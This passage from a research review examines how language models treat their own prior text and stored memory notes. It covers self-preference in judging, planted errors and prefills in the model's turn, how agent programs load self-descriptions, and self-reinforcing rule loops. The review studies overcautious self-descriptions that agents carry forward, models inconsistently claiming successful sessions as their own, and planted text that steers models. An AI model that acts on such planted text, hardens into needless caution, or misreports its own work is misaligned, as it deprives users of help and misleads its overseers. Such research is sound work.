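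Seven of the ten models gave their own selections higher ratings on average. But most judges agreed that some models made better selections, and some judges were stricter than others. After the researchers adjusted for both and excluded two judges that put more than four fifths of their ratings on two neighboring scores, the average difference between ratings of a model's own selections and those of others was 0.003 on a seven-point scale. Individual judges still varied a great deal.

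This result is evidence against the idea that judges favor their own work merely because it matches their standards, since each model had picked the elements it considered most useful. It is consistent with both the familiarity explanation and recognition by wording, because every selection used the same ready-made sentences. However, the task is very different from giving medical advice, where standards may matter more.

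Some apparent self-preference may be a general preference for text written by language models. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalyzes an experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which five models from 2023 and 2024 chose between descriptions written by people and by models. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. After accounting for how appealing each model's text was and how much each judge favored model-written text, the models chose their own descriptions only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected.

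The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from −0.8 to 4.6 points, so a small preference for their own text remains possible. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the question bears on its business, but the calculations use public data. The finding also suggests caution about the 2024 summarization study, in which all three models preferred their own summaries most strongly when a person had written the other one.

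### From grading to acting

The grading experiments offer limited support for the second premise, that a model's earlier text influences it partly because the text is its own. Some judges favor their own text by more than its quality explains, even when the text is not in an assistant turn or labeled as theirs. But familiar wording could account for much of this extra preference. If so, another model's text in the same style would get a similar advantage, and an agent might rate a note highly even if it had not written it.

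An agent could rate a note highly because it is well written and still not believe it or do what it says. A judge has to choose between texts or score them, whereas an agent that opens a note usually has no other text to compare it with and has to decide what to do next.

Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, came closer to this situation by testing whether models defend their own drafts. Four mid-tier models wrote replies that had to follow instructions such as using only capital letters or including a certain word. When a program found that a draft broke an instruction, the researchers offered a small edit that the program confirmed would fix it. The model that wrote the draft stayed in the same conversation, with the draft in its own assistant turn, and decided whether to accept the edit. A different model made the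 same decision in a new conversation.

Across 85 drafts, the models that wrote them rejected 15.3% of the correct edits, and other models rejected 20.4%. The 5.1-point gap could be due to chance, and the study could not rule out effects smaller than about 13 points. The comparison also depended on which model served as the outsider, because some were much stricter than others. Still, the study found no sign that models resisted edits because the drafts were their own. In 38 of the 39 cases in which a model rejected an edit to its own draft, it cited a supposed flaw in the edit, such as spoiling a limerick's rhyme scheme.

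In the latitude test, by contrast, Gemma often kept its first answer when an adviser disagreed. It could not look up the latitude, whereas a model can check whether a sentence is in capital letters. A line such as "I tend to be overcautious" is more like the latitude because it is harder to check. To find out whether it matters that an agent wrote such a line itself, an experimenter would have to give agents the same self-description in their own wording and in another model's, and compare what they do afterwards.

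## Which cues make a text count as the model's own

Whether a stored note has any special influence on the agent that wrote it depends on what makes a text count as the model's own, which could be its position in an assistant turn, the fact that the model wrote it, or a statement that the model wrote it.

### The same error in two places

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests whether models respond differently to a planted error when it appears in their own turn rather than in the user's message. In one example, the user asks what 1 + 1 is. When the assistant turn already contained "The answer is 3" and the model continued from there, it ended its turn without correcting the error. When the user's message contained both the question and the wrong answer, the model replied in a new turn that the answer was 2.

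The test had 286 trivial questions like this one, 1,313 school math problems with a mistake that GPT-4.1 had added to the worked solution, and 448 harder math problems with mistakes that a language model had really made. Tsui measured how often a model still reached the right answer and defined the *self-correction blind spot* as

$$1-\frac{P(\text{correct}\mid\text{error in the model's turn})}{P(\text{correct}\mid\text{error in the user's message})}$$

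The division corrects for problems that the model can't solve in either version. A blind spot of 0 means that the error's position makes no difference, and a blind spot of 1 means that the model never recovers from an error in its own turn. On the school problems, Llama-3.1-8B reached the right answer 65.2% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 1.9% when it was in its own turn, so its blind spot was 1 − 0.019/0.652, or about 0.97.

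The average over 14 open models without reasoning was 64.5%. The table gives their average accuracy, and its last column gives their accuracy when Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's turn.

| Questions | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's turn | Error in the model's turn, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| School math | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
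| Harder math | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout recovered from 97.6% of the errors in its own turn, but Qwen3-14B recovered from only 0.4%. Two closed models also had blind spots, Claude 3.5 Haiku at 52.5% and Claude Sonnet 4 at 41.4%.

However, the two versions differ in more than the role. After a complete answer in an assistant turn, the most likely next token is often the marker that ends the turn, so the model may stop before it can write a correction, whereas after a user's message it has to write a reply. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the role from the place in the turn, and limits the conclusions to conversational role rather than authorship. The models had not written the planted errors in either version.

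### Why the models leave the error alone

Tsui's explanation is that post-training data rarely include examples of an assistant correcting itself. To check this, Tsui counted words that often introduce second thoughts, such as "Wait", "However" and "Hmm", in post-training datasets. In five collections of ordinary assistant replies, the typical example contained none, and at least 95% of examples contained no more than one. In two large collections written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 in one and 170 in the other.

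If the models only lack the habit of correcting themselves, a one-word prompt should be enough to make them do it. Adding "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, although the error stayed in the assistant turn. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. The models could therefore correct text in their own turn once the next word made a correction likely, which is hard to explain if they leave errors alone because they trust that text.

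Tsui also trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 worked solutions by a reasoning model, which reduced Llama's blind spot by 76.0%. More than 98% of the solutions were not about math, yet Llama improved on math problems, so it seems to have learned a habit rather than math.

Some of that reduction comes from how the ratio is calculated. After the training, Llama's accuracy on school problems with the error in the user's message fell from 65.2% to 55.6%, which makes the ratio look better. But its accuracy with the error in its own turn rose from 1.9% to 36.3%, so most of the improvement was real.

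Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. Qwen3-14B can run with reasoning on or off, and when the errors were in its own turn, its average accuracy was 11.7% with reasoning off and 84.3% with it on. Adding "Wait" with reasoning off raised accuracy to 86.8%.

Tsui then looked inside Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B for a trace of the role, using a method similar to Armstrong's with yes and no. For each question $i$, let $h^{(i)}$ be the network's internal numbers at the last token of the error. The average difference between the two versions gives a direction:

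$$d=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{(i)}_{\text{model's turn}}-h^{(i)}_{\text{user's message}}\right)$$

Subtracting a multiple of $d$ while the model reads an error in its own turn makes its internal state more like the state for a user's error. Subtracting three times $d$ raised Llama's accuracy on the school problems from 1.9% to 25.8%, while subtracting a random direction of the same length left it at 1.9%. Although $d$ came from the school problems, it also helped on the other two sets. When five times $d$ was subtracted, Llama sometimes wrote the marker that opens a new assistant turn before it corrected the error, as if it were replying to a user.

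These models therefore represent whose turn a text is in, and that representation affects whether they correct errors in the text. Other factors also matter. Steering raised Llama's correction rate less than halfway to the 65.2% it reached when the error was in the user's message. "Wait" moved the internal state by less than a tenth of $d$, so "Wait" must work in some other way.

### Mistakes the models really made

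Planted errors are convenient because the models can usually fix them. Tsui also tested real math and factual errors that Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B had made and not corrected, by putting them in a user's message. The formula isn't useful for these errors because the models had, by definition, failed to correct them in their own turn. Tsui therefore reported only the share the models corrected when the error came from the user. That share ranged from 4.3% to 10.8%, depending on the model and benchmark.

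Llama-3.1-8B recovered from 65.2% of the errors planted in the school problems and 18.1% of those planted in the harder ones when the errors appeared in a user's message. It recovered from only 9.9% and 4.3% of its real math errors on two benchmarks. A small model that gets a problem wrong often can't solve it, and presenting the error as someone else's doesn't help in those cases.

Tsui calls the range a lower bound, because a model may know enough to catch an error and still miss it in a user's message. Leaving out one benchmark's hardest problems raised the three models' scores to between 10.5% and 12.5%. But some of the successes may be due to luck, and Tsui did not measure how often the models would have solved these problems on a second try with no error in the context. Larger models probably know how to fix more of their mistakes, so position could matter more for them, but Tsui did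 not test that.

### The same claim as a thought, a message or a memory

The experiments in *The Self-Correction Illusion* avoid the problem of the model ending its turn too soon. The researchers put a wrong claim in the model's written reasoning, then asked it in a later message to audit that reasoning and name any mistake. In some versions, they also showed the model an identical copy of the claim before this request, either as a user's message, as a calculator's output, or in a block marked as memory in the system prompt.

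The experiment covered nine models in 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 problems each. In 10 of the 12, copying the claim into at least one outside role, such as a user's message or a memory block, made the model clearly more likely to name it as wrong. The largest gain in each of the 10 was between 23 and 93 percentage points. On math problems, Qwen2.5-72B named the error 16.7% of the time when the claim was only in its reasoning and 70.0% when a copy was in the memory block. Llama-3.3-70B went from 0% to 86.7% with the memory block but only to 3.3% with the calculator. On logic puzzles, Llama named the error most often when the copy was a user's message.

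The copy also draws the model's attention to the claim, which could raise the rate by itself. To test this, the researchers repeated the claim inside the model's own reasoning, which raised the rate by only 6.7 points, a difference that could be chance. They also tried copies with brackets, a prefix or a neutral tag but no role. For Qwen2.5-72B, these copies raised the rate by 17 to 23 points, compared with 53 for the memory block. Setting the claim apart from the rest of the text explains somewhat less than half of the gain, and the remaining 30 points came from the block's role and label.

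The figures exaggerate how often this would matter, because the researchers kept only problems on which the model had failed to flag the error without an audit. The final answers hardly improved. The models often reached the right answer without mentioning the wrong claim, so the role mainly changed whether they pointed out the error.

In a different test, on problems the models could solve, Qwen2.5-72B adopted a wrong claim far more often when the claim appeared in its own reasoning than when it came from an outside role. An instruction to treat the memory as true removed most of the protection that the outside role gave.

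In these experiments, models treated text in the memory block like text from an outside source, although an agent's memory usually contains notes it wrote itself. If this holds for real notes, a model would be more likely to challenge its old claims once they are stored in memory, at least when someone asks it to check them.

### Certainty about the next word

To test real authorship, an experimenter has to keep the position the same and change the writer. G. and Lindsey did this and measured how certain a model was about each next token as it read a finished text. Their measure is *entropy*, which for a distribution that gives token $v$ the probability $p_v$ is

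$$H=-\sum_v p_v\ln p_v$$

Entropy, in nats, is 0 if the model gives all the probability to one token, 0.69 if two tokens are equally likely, and 1.39 if four are.

The post-trained Llama-3.1-70B had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 on web pages. This difference is weak evidence about the effect of authorship, because web pages differ from chat replies in many other ways. G. and Lindsey therefore had Llama read its own answers and those of four other models in three formats: in an assistant turn, in a user turn and without chat formatting.

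The model's entropy was lowest on its own answers in all three formats, and the gap between these and other answers was largest in the assistant turn. Authorship therefore affected entropy even when the formatting gave no hint of it, and placing an answer in the assistant turn lowered entropy further. The base version of Llama showed no such gap, and the format had only a small effect on its entropy.

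To test whether Llama's answers were easier to predict than the others, G. and Lindsey had each of the five models read all five sets of answers, this time only in the assistant turn. Each model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. If Llama's answers had been the easiest for every model, the other four would also have had their lowest entropy on them.

They then compared models of different sizes. The effect was essentially absent at about 2 billion parameters and grew with size. At around 70 billion parameters, a model's entropy was 0.1 to 0.4 nats lower on its own text than on other models' text. All the models are well behind current ones, as G. and Lindsey point out, so the effect in today's largest models is unknown.

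### Where the effect appears in training

G. and Lindsey traced the effect through the training of OLMo-3 32B, an open model whose developers have released a version from each stage. The base model showed no difference between its own text and other models' text. The developers then trained it in three stages:

- Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example replies, produced the effect but only in the assistant turn. In the user turn and without formatting, entropy was higher on the model's own text than on the others'.
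- Direct preference optimization, which makes a preferred reply more likely than a rejected one, extended the effect to all three formats.
- Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers widened the gap everywhere, and mostly outside the assistant turn.

The effect does not seem to require practice on the model's own output, because the first two stages train on replies that the model did not write. G. and Lindsey find this surprising and can't fully explain it. They suggest that training only on assistant turns makes a model more confident in those turns, and that this confidence then reinforces itself. The result comes from one model, so other developers' methods may lead to a different order. For memory notes, the effect's spread beyond the assistant turn matters most, since notes never arrive in that turn.

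The effect also holds when the models play a character. When a system prompt told all five models to act as pirates, or as scientists, each model still had its lowest entropy on its own text. But entropy also depended on the character. G. and Lindsey had Llama write in eight characters and then read each text in each character. Its entropy was lower when the same character wrote and read the text, and lowest when that character was the default assistant.

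### Why low entropy shows recognition but not trust

When G. and Lindsey say that a model "recognizes" its own text, they mean only that its output distribution depends on whether it wrote the text. This kind of recognition may be little more than the text matching the model's predictions.

To test this, they measured how one new token changes entropy. The *surprise* of a token is $S=-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave it. They took a fixed context, added a single token that was more or less likely, and compared the entropy before ($H$) and after ($H'$). The results roughly fitted a straight line:

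$$\frac{H'-H}{H}\approx a\,\frac{S-H}{H}+\beta$$

A token drawn from the model's own distribution has an average surprise of $H$, so the fraction on the right measures how much more surprising the token was than expected. The model became less certain after unexpected tokens and more certain after expected ones. The strength of this effect, $a$, was about the same for the base model on web text and for the post-trained model both on web text and in a chat. But $\beta$ was clearly negative only in the chat, where entropy fell even after a token that was exactly as surprising as expected.

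G. and Lindsey also changed Llama's internal representation of surprise directly. Pushing it towards low surprise lowered the entropy, and pushing it towards high surprise raised it. A model's own text consists mostly of tokens it expected, so this mechanism would lower entropy on that text even if the model did not represent who wrote it. Someone else's text might have the same effect if the model found it equally predictable, but the grid did not include such a text. Wataoka and colleagues made a similar argument about self-preference in grading.

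Low entropy doesn't show that a model trusts a claim, because entropy measures how concentrated the probabilities are, not which tokens they favor. After reading its own claim, a model might assign nearly all the probability to "However" as the next word, and so have low entropy just before rejecting the claim. It can also predict with near certainty how a wrong answer continues. To measure trust, an experimenter would have to check whether the model keeps a claim, repeats it or acts on it, as in the tests with latitudes. G. and Lindsey did not do this with the five sets of answers.

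Another of their experiments shows that the effect depends on more than the words and who wrote them. They asked Llama either to "Think of a food" and explain why it was interesting, or to describe haggis and explain why it was interesting. They then started both replies with "Haggis is", the model's own opening for the second request. Entropy over the rest of the reply was higher after the first request than after the second. The same happened with seven other subjects, including sports and philosophers.

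Both times, the assistant turn was prefilled with the same words, which the model had produced itself, but they fitted the request only once. The post-trained model had apparently settled on a topic before writing its first word, and that topic was usually not haggis. A note from an earlier session could be unfamiliar for the same reason if the model would not write it in the new context.

### Asking a model whether it wrote its turn

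Models can sometimes also identify whether a reply is theirs when asked. Using the same kind of prompts as in the haggis test, G. and Lindsey told Llama there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the start of its answer, and asked for its verdict after it had finished. For five subjects on which the model reliably reacted to short prefills, the probability it gave that the text was prefilled ranged from 0.56 to 0.99.

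While a model writes, it keeps a record of its internal computations for every earlier token. G. and Lindsey replaced the record for the vague request with the record for the specific one, so that a reply about haggis matched the stored request. The probability of the verdict "prefilled" then fell below 0.01 for four subjects and to 0.16 for the fifth. The replacement worked even when made after the answer was complete, which suggests that the model compares its reply with the request only when it has to give a verdict. The part of the change that lay along the representations of surprise and entropy had no effect, so the stated verdict and the drop in entropy must come from different mechanisms.

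*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports a similar result for Claude Opus 4.1. When researchers put an out-of-place word in its reply, the model often apologized and called it an accident. When they also inserted the internal pattern for that word into the model's processing before the word appeared, the model tended to accept the word as intended. Inserting the pattern after the word did not have this effect.

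Both verdicts depended on internal records from before the reply, and a new session does not have those records. An agent that reads an old note would have to rely on other cues, such as style.

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, studied the cues with more models. They wrote 1,527 harmless either-or questions, such as whether the model prefers indie or blockbuster games, and kept the ones a model answered consistently over seven rewordings. They then inserted text arguing for or against the model's usual choice into its reasoning, the start of its answer or an earlier turn. They measured *detection* (whether the model said afterwards that some of the text was not its own) and *resistance* (whether its final choice went against the inserted text).

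When forced to answer without reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of the planted texts that opposed its preference, and never flagged a text it had written. Wang and colleagues report this as a balanced accuracy of 55% to 68%, which is the average of the detection rate and the share of genuine texts it correctly accepted. Guessing would give 50%. With the strongest prompt, Opus detected 95% of the texts planted in its reasoning.

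Whether a model detected planted text was almost unrelated to whether it resisted that text, with a correlation of 0.08 across all eight models. When the researchers planted the start of an answer, Opus flagged the text but still followed it in 28% of cases. When they planted an earlier turn, Opus returned to its usual choice without flagging anything in 28% of cases.

Detection and resistance seem to depend on different cues. Having another model reword the planted reasoning made Anthropic's models much more likely to detect it but did not consistently change their resistance. Every model, however, was far more likely to resist a text that opposed its usual choice than one that supported it. This partly follows from the design, because a model that resists a text supporting its usual choice has to give up that choice. But it also shows that a model can abandon words in its own turn because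 it disagrees with them, without any sign that it thinks someone else wrote them.

Longer records of agents at work are harder to judge. Gemini models and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim a coding session as their own if it had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 denied having written nearly every session, including most of its own successful ones. In one set of records, hidden formatting tags revealed that another model had written the text, and the models' answers changed when the researchers removed the tags.

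In a cleaner test, 14 models judged chats in which the researchers had replaced some assistant turns. The best, Opus 4.6, scored 0.80 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of replaced and original turns. But when the models were only asked to continue the chat, they almost never mentioned the replacement, and only Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did.

### Telling the model who wrote the text

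The remaining cue is a statement of who wrote the text. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models judge their work more favorably when it appears in their own turn, but that telling them they wrote it has little effect by itself.

Kumaran and colleagues, however, eliminated Gemma's bias towards its first answer by crediting the answer to another model. Both results can be true if a statement about who wrote a text can cancel the effect of the text's position but can't replace it. In the latitude test, the answer was in an assistant turn, and the new wording was an instruction to disregard that cue. A statement attached to text in a user's message has no such cue to cancel. This is a guess, because the two studies used different tasks and the wording in the latitude test also changed in other ways.

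Names have larger effects on grading, but these may not be due to ownership. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude judge blog posts written by all three, with no names, true names or false names. Claude's posts scored 60% under their true name and 18.48% when labeled as Gemini's. Gemini chose its own posts 45.3% of the time when it saw no names, but only 11.32% when it saw the true ones. If models favored whatever carried their name, Gemini should have rated its posts higher with true names than with none.

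Chae and colleagues point out that real model names have reputations, so a shift in scores may reflect what a judge has learned about "Claude" or "Gemini" rather than whether it thinks it wrote the text. The label "you wrote this" avoids that problem because it doesn't name a model.

The table lists each cue with the main evidence for it. The last two columns show how much of this evidence comes from a few mostly older models.

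| Cue | What researchers found | Main weakness | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the assistant turn | Tsui: models corrected planted errors far less often in their own turn, with an average blind spot of 64.5% | Only 4.3% to 10.8% of real errors corrected when shown as a user's | 14 open models without reasoning; three small ones for real errors |
| Position in the model's reasoning | *The Self-Correction Illusion*: models named an error more often when a copy had an outside role, in 10 of 12 combinations | Final answers hardly improved | Nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 |
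| Real authorship | G. and Lindsey: each model had its lowest entropy on its own answers | Predictable text by another author might have the same effect | Five open models in the grid; OLMo-3 32B for training stages |
| Style | Wang and colleagues: rewording by another model made planted text easier to detect | Little consistent effect on whether the model followed the text | Strongest in Anthropic's models |
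| Agreement with what the model would say | Wang and colleagues: models returned to their usual choice when planted text opposed it | Works without any sign that the model knows who wrote the text | Eight models |
| Statement that the model wrote the text | Khullar and colleagues: little effect by itself | Tested on models' judgments of their work, not on notes | Ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI |
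| Statement that another model wrote the text | Kumaran and colleagues: removed the bias towards a first answer | The new wording changed more than the author | Gemma 3 12B |

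## What the findings predict for self-descriptions kept in memory notes

A text's position in an assistant turn, its characteristic wording or a statement of authorship can mark it as a model's own. The third premise is that these marks survive when a program saves the text and loads it into a later session. Tracing a note through the software shows which marks can survive. The fourth premise is that findings about answers also hold for self-descriptions. This is harder to test because most experiments so far used answers that were right or wrong.

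### How a note reaches a new session

Some agent programs paste notes into the system prompt. OpenClaw includes SOUL.md and its memory file, MEMORY.md, under the heading "Project Context". Hermes, another agent program, opens its system prompt with SOUL.md, followed by the tool guidance and project files, according to Nous Research's *Prompt Assembly*.

Other notes arrive in a user message. Claude Code delivers its CLAUDE.md file this way, after the system prompt. People write most of that file, but the model adds lines when a user asks, so a user message may contain the model's own words. Anthropic doesn't state which role Claude Code gives to the notes the model keeps for itself.

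The model gets the remaining notes as tool results, after it asks for them. Anthropic's memory tool works like this, and so do OpenClaw's daily notes. *Memorix* (2026) gives the example of skills, which are stored instructions for particular kinds of work. The agent sees only a skill's name and description until it decides to fetch the rest. A self-description in such a file affects a session only if the model opens the file.

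The way a self-description reaches the model can change even when the file containing it does not. For example, OpenClaw can run on top of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. In May 2026, OpenClaw sent SOUL.md and MEMORY.md to Codex together, as configuration instructions. By July, it was sending SOUL.md as developer instructions and normally replacing MEMORY.md with a short pointer that told the model to search its memory. When OpenClaw ran on other software, both files still went into the system prompt. With Codex, the line "I tend to be overcautious" could therefore arrive as a developer instruction if the agent had saved it in SOUL.md, or as a search result if it had saved it in MEMORY.md.

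This matters because developers train models to treat roles differently. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which described how the company wanted its models to behave, ranked instructions by the role of the message containing them. It also told models not to let their own previous messages influence how they interpreted higher-ranking principles. The table shows how the *Model Spec* ranking applies to each route, and to an ordinary reply for comparison.

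| Where the text is | Example | Source implied by the role | Authority in the 2025 *Model Spec* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant turn | A reply earlier in the same chat | The model | None |
| Tool result | Anthropic's memory tool, OpenClaw's daily notes | A program | None |
| User message | CLAUDE.md in Claude Code | The user | User |
| System prompt | SOUL.md in OpenClaw and Hermes | The developer | Developer |

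Under these rules, a sentence the model writes has no authority in that chat. If the agent saves the sentence to SOUL.md and a program pastes it into the system prompt, it can have the same authority as the developer's instructions. This applied only to unquoted plain text, because quoted text had no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction granted it some. OpenClaw's prompt comes close to granting it by telling the model to treat memory notes as "instruction context or user memory" and not as information about how OpenClaw works.

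OpenAI conceded that its models did not yet fully follow the 2025 rules, and it replaced those rules in October 2026. The new version has a subsection on how conversations and memories should inform how the model understands people's intentions and preferences, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). This guidance covers what memories reveal about users but leaves open how a model should treat a memory about itself.

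### What should weaken and what should remain

The effect of text appearing in the assistant turn should be weaker for memory notes, because no documented method of loading them puts them there. Based on the experiments with planted errors, an agent may therefore criticize an old note more readily than something it just wrote. But the experiments that placed errors in a memory block included a request for an audit, and an agent that loads its notes before a programming task usually gets no such request.

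Familiar wording may still influence an agent when it rereads its notes, since post-trained models react differently to their own text even outside an assistant turn. But the wording can become unfamiliar when developers replace the model, users edit the file, or the agent rewrites its notes to save space. Rewriting could also make a user's claim more familiar. If an agent condenses a file that contains a user's remark about the agent, it puts the remark in its own words. Any advantage of familiar wording would then go to a claim that the agent never made.

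A note's content should influence an agent regardless of who wrote it. An essay praising Putin raised GPT-4o's ratings of him even when a user supplied the essay. Similarly, a developer's note describing an agent as cautious should have much of the same effect as one the agent wrote itself. To show that ownership matters, a test has to find an effect beyond that of the content.

A self-description placed in the system prompt may also act as an instruction. Developers often phrase instructions as descriptions, such as "You are a helpful assistant", and models learn to act on them. A model might therefore take "I tend to be overcautious" as a request to be overcautious, although the agent may have written it to admit a fault. However, Anthropic warns that Claude follows vague instructions less reliably than specific ones, and recommends "Use 2-space indentation" over "Format code properly".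 A remark about a general tendency is closer to the vague kind, so it may have less effect.

A heading that says the model wrote the notes itself should have little effect on its own, since telling models that they had written a text had little effect on how they judged it. A heading that credits the notes to another model might have more effect, as that attribution did in the latitude test.

The table lists these predictions along with a result that would count against each one.

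| Source of influence | Effect of saving and reloading the text | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant turn | Removes it | When asked to check both, an agent criticizes an old note more readily than its latest turn | It criticizes both equally often |
| Familiar wording | Keeps it if the same model reads the unedited text | An agent favors a description in its own wording slightly over a paraphrase by another model | The paraphrase has the same effect |
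| Content | Keeps it | A description shifts what the agent writes, whoever wrote the description | The agent's output is the same without the note |
| Authority of the role | Adds it in a system prompt or user message | A description in the system prompt changes conduct more than the same words in a tool result | Both have the same effect |
| Heading that names the author | Depends on the program | "You wrote this" has little effect by itself | Adding the heading clearly changes conduct |

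### Where the predictions conflict

Moving a sentence from the chat to the system prompt should make the agent both more critical of the sentence and more likely to follow it. Being in the system prompt does not rule out criticism, since the memory block that helped models name an error was also there. An agent might find fault with its self-description when asked to review it, yet still act on it the rest of the time. An experiment that measured only the agent's comments on its notes would miss their effect on its other behavior.

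If familiar wording makes a model trust a stored self-description more, it also has the opposite effect from the missing assistant turn. But familiar wording may not increase trust, because a model can be certain of the next word without trusting the claim. No existing experiment measures both effects on the same stored sentence, so we don't yet know which is larger.

The words around a note could also affect whether the agent believes it. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, an instruction to treat the memory as true removed most of the protection that an outside role gave against wrong claims. *MemGuard* (2026), a system for managing agents' memories, instead uses a prompt that tells the agent to check whether a memory applies to the current task, not to treat memory as ground truth, and not to follow a memory that the current observation contradicts. The last rule works for a note about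 where a button is on a web page, because the agent can look at the page. But an agent that has just started a session has observed nothing about its own caution, so the rule gives it no reason to doubt a note that describes how cautious it is.

### Reviewing work in a fresh session

The closest test on ordinary work compared reviews in the session that produced the work with reviews in a new session. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 produce 30 pieces of work in Korean, ten each of Python code, technical documents and presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors, 150 in all, such as off-by-one bugs, wrong figures or contradictions.

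Opus then reviewed each piece three times under each of four conditions. The table gives the results as percentages. Precision is the share of the reviewer's findings that matched a planted error, and recall is the share of planted errors that the reviewer found. F1 combines the two. Song calculated F1 for each piece and then averaged the scores.

| Review | What the reviewer had in its context | Precision | Recall | F1 |
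|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The work only | 31.5 | 27.1 | 28.6 |
| Same session, one review | The whole history | 26.2 | 28.3 | 27.1 |
| Fresh session with the request | The work and the prompt that led to it | 27.4 | 21.8 | 23.8 |
| Same session, second review | The whole history and the first review | 21.0 | 22.7 | 21.7 |

The fresh session did clearly better than a second review in the same session (p = 0.004 after correction for multiple comparisons), but not reliably better than a single review in the same session (p = 0.26). The second comparison matters most for notes, and there a reviewer with the full history found about as many errors as one that saw only the work.

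An earlier version of the paper reported a clear advantage over both. That result came from the first run, in which the fresh session scored 37.2 against 25.7 for a single same-session review. In the second run, the fresh session scored lower, 25.0 against 28.6. Song later excluded the third run of the single same-session review because 92% of its descriptions of errors appeared word for word in the script that had written the results file. With that run included, the fresh session's advantage would have been significant (p = 0.043). The conclusion therefore depends on excluding that run, which seems right.

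Language also confounds the comparison, because the reviewers in fresh sessions wrote in English and those in the original session wrote in Korean. Models may review better in English, but the program that matched findings to planted errors compared them with Korean descriptions, so it may have missed some matches in the English reviews. Song can't say which effect is larger.

Even a clean result from this experiment would give weak support at best to the prediction that agents criticize old notes more readily. A fresh session removes both the assistant turn and a history of perhaps 50,000 tokens, including the instructions and the reasoning behind the work, and any of these could explain a difference. The errors were inserted deliberately and were not mistakes that the model had overlooked. The reviewers had a list of things to check, and they were reviewing code and facts rather than self-descriptions.

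The fresh reviewer that saw the original request along with the work scored 4.8 points lower than the one that saw only the work (p = 0.057). Song suggests that any trace of how the work was produced may make a reviewer less critical. If so, an agent might scrutinize a note less when the note also records why it was written. But the difference could be due to chance, and recording reasons has advantages.

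### Agents that reuse their own records

Many agents store records of completed tasks and retrieve them as examples for new ones. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three such agents, mostly with GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model. One wrote code to answer questions about medical records, one planned routes for a self-driving car, and one identified attacks on computer networks. When a new task closely resembled a stored one, the agent's output tended to resemble the stored output too, which the researchers call *experience-following*.

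Whether it helped depended on what the agent had stored. The table compares three policies by the percentage of tasks each agent got right.

| Agent | Fixed set of examples | Stores everything it does | Stores only correct work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical records | 16.9 | 13.0 | 38.9 |
| Driving | 40.5 | 32.5 | 50.9 |
| Network attacks | 60.3 | 60.0 | 63.3 |

Storing everything made the first two agents worse than storing nothing, because they copied their own mistakes into new tasks and then stored the results. The experiment shows that saved text continues to influence an agent in later sessions. It doesn't show that it matters whether the agent wrote the text itself, since the researchers never gave the agents equally flawed records from another source. The best storage policy also required someone who knew the right answers, which aren't available for self-descriptions.

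Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, studied something closer to a self-description. (This is not the Wang team that planted text in models' turns.) Their agents drew general rules from records of earlier tasks and followed the rules in later ones. The researchers describe a loop:

$$\text{rule}\;\to\;\text{conduct}\;\to\;\text{record of the conduct}\;\to\;\text{new rule}$$

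When an agent acts on a mistaken rule and stores a record of those actions, it may later infer the same rule from the record. Deleting the original rule doesn't prevent this, because the record remains.

One study compared agents that stored their rules with agents that made up rules for each task and then discarded them but kept the records. Both kinds practiced over ten rounds and then did new tasks.

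| Model and task | Success with rules discarded | Success with rules kept |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, household chores | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout, online shopping | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household chores | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, online shopping | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Discarding the rules was better in all four cases, though only slightly for the stronger model on chores. This is good evidence that stored conclusions can do more harm than stored records. It doesn't prove the loop, because old rules might be harmful simply because they don't fit new tasks, and Wang and colleagues found only statistical associations between earlier rules and similar later ones. The agents could also still pass on mistakes through the records.

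Self-descriptions fit the loop well. An agent that writes "I tend to be overcautious" has generalized from a few episodes. That conclusion then affects how the agent behaves, and the agent draws on that behavior the next time it describes itself.

An ordinary note can also turn into a self-description. Anthropic lists four kinds of notes that Claude saves for itself, covering the user, the user's corrections, the project, and where to find outside information, and none is meant for the model's own traits. But a user's correction such as "you didn't need to ask before deleting that test file" could become "I ask too often before deleting files" and later "I tend to be overcautious".

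Each rewriting of a self-description would remove a detail that limited its claim. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) describes the same kind of loss for facts. An agent has to decide what to keep before it knows what future tasks will require, so its summaries drop specific values, and each further rewriting can drop more. The paper's benchmark covers 6 scenarios, 10 memory systems and 6 models, over 50 to 200 sessions. Agents could still give well-formed replies after their memory had lost a value they needed, so fluent answers did not show that the memory was intact. Replacing the model that maintained a memory also made the memory lose facts, but systems that retrieve stored text were almost unaffected. A short profile that the agent keeps rewriting is more likely to lose details in this way than a log of dated episodes.

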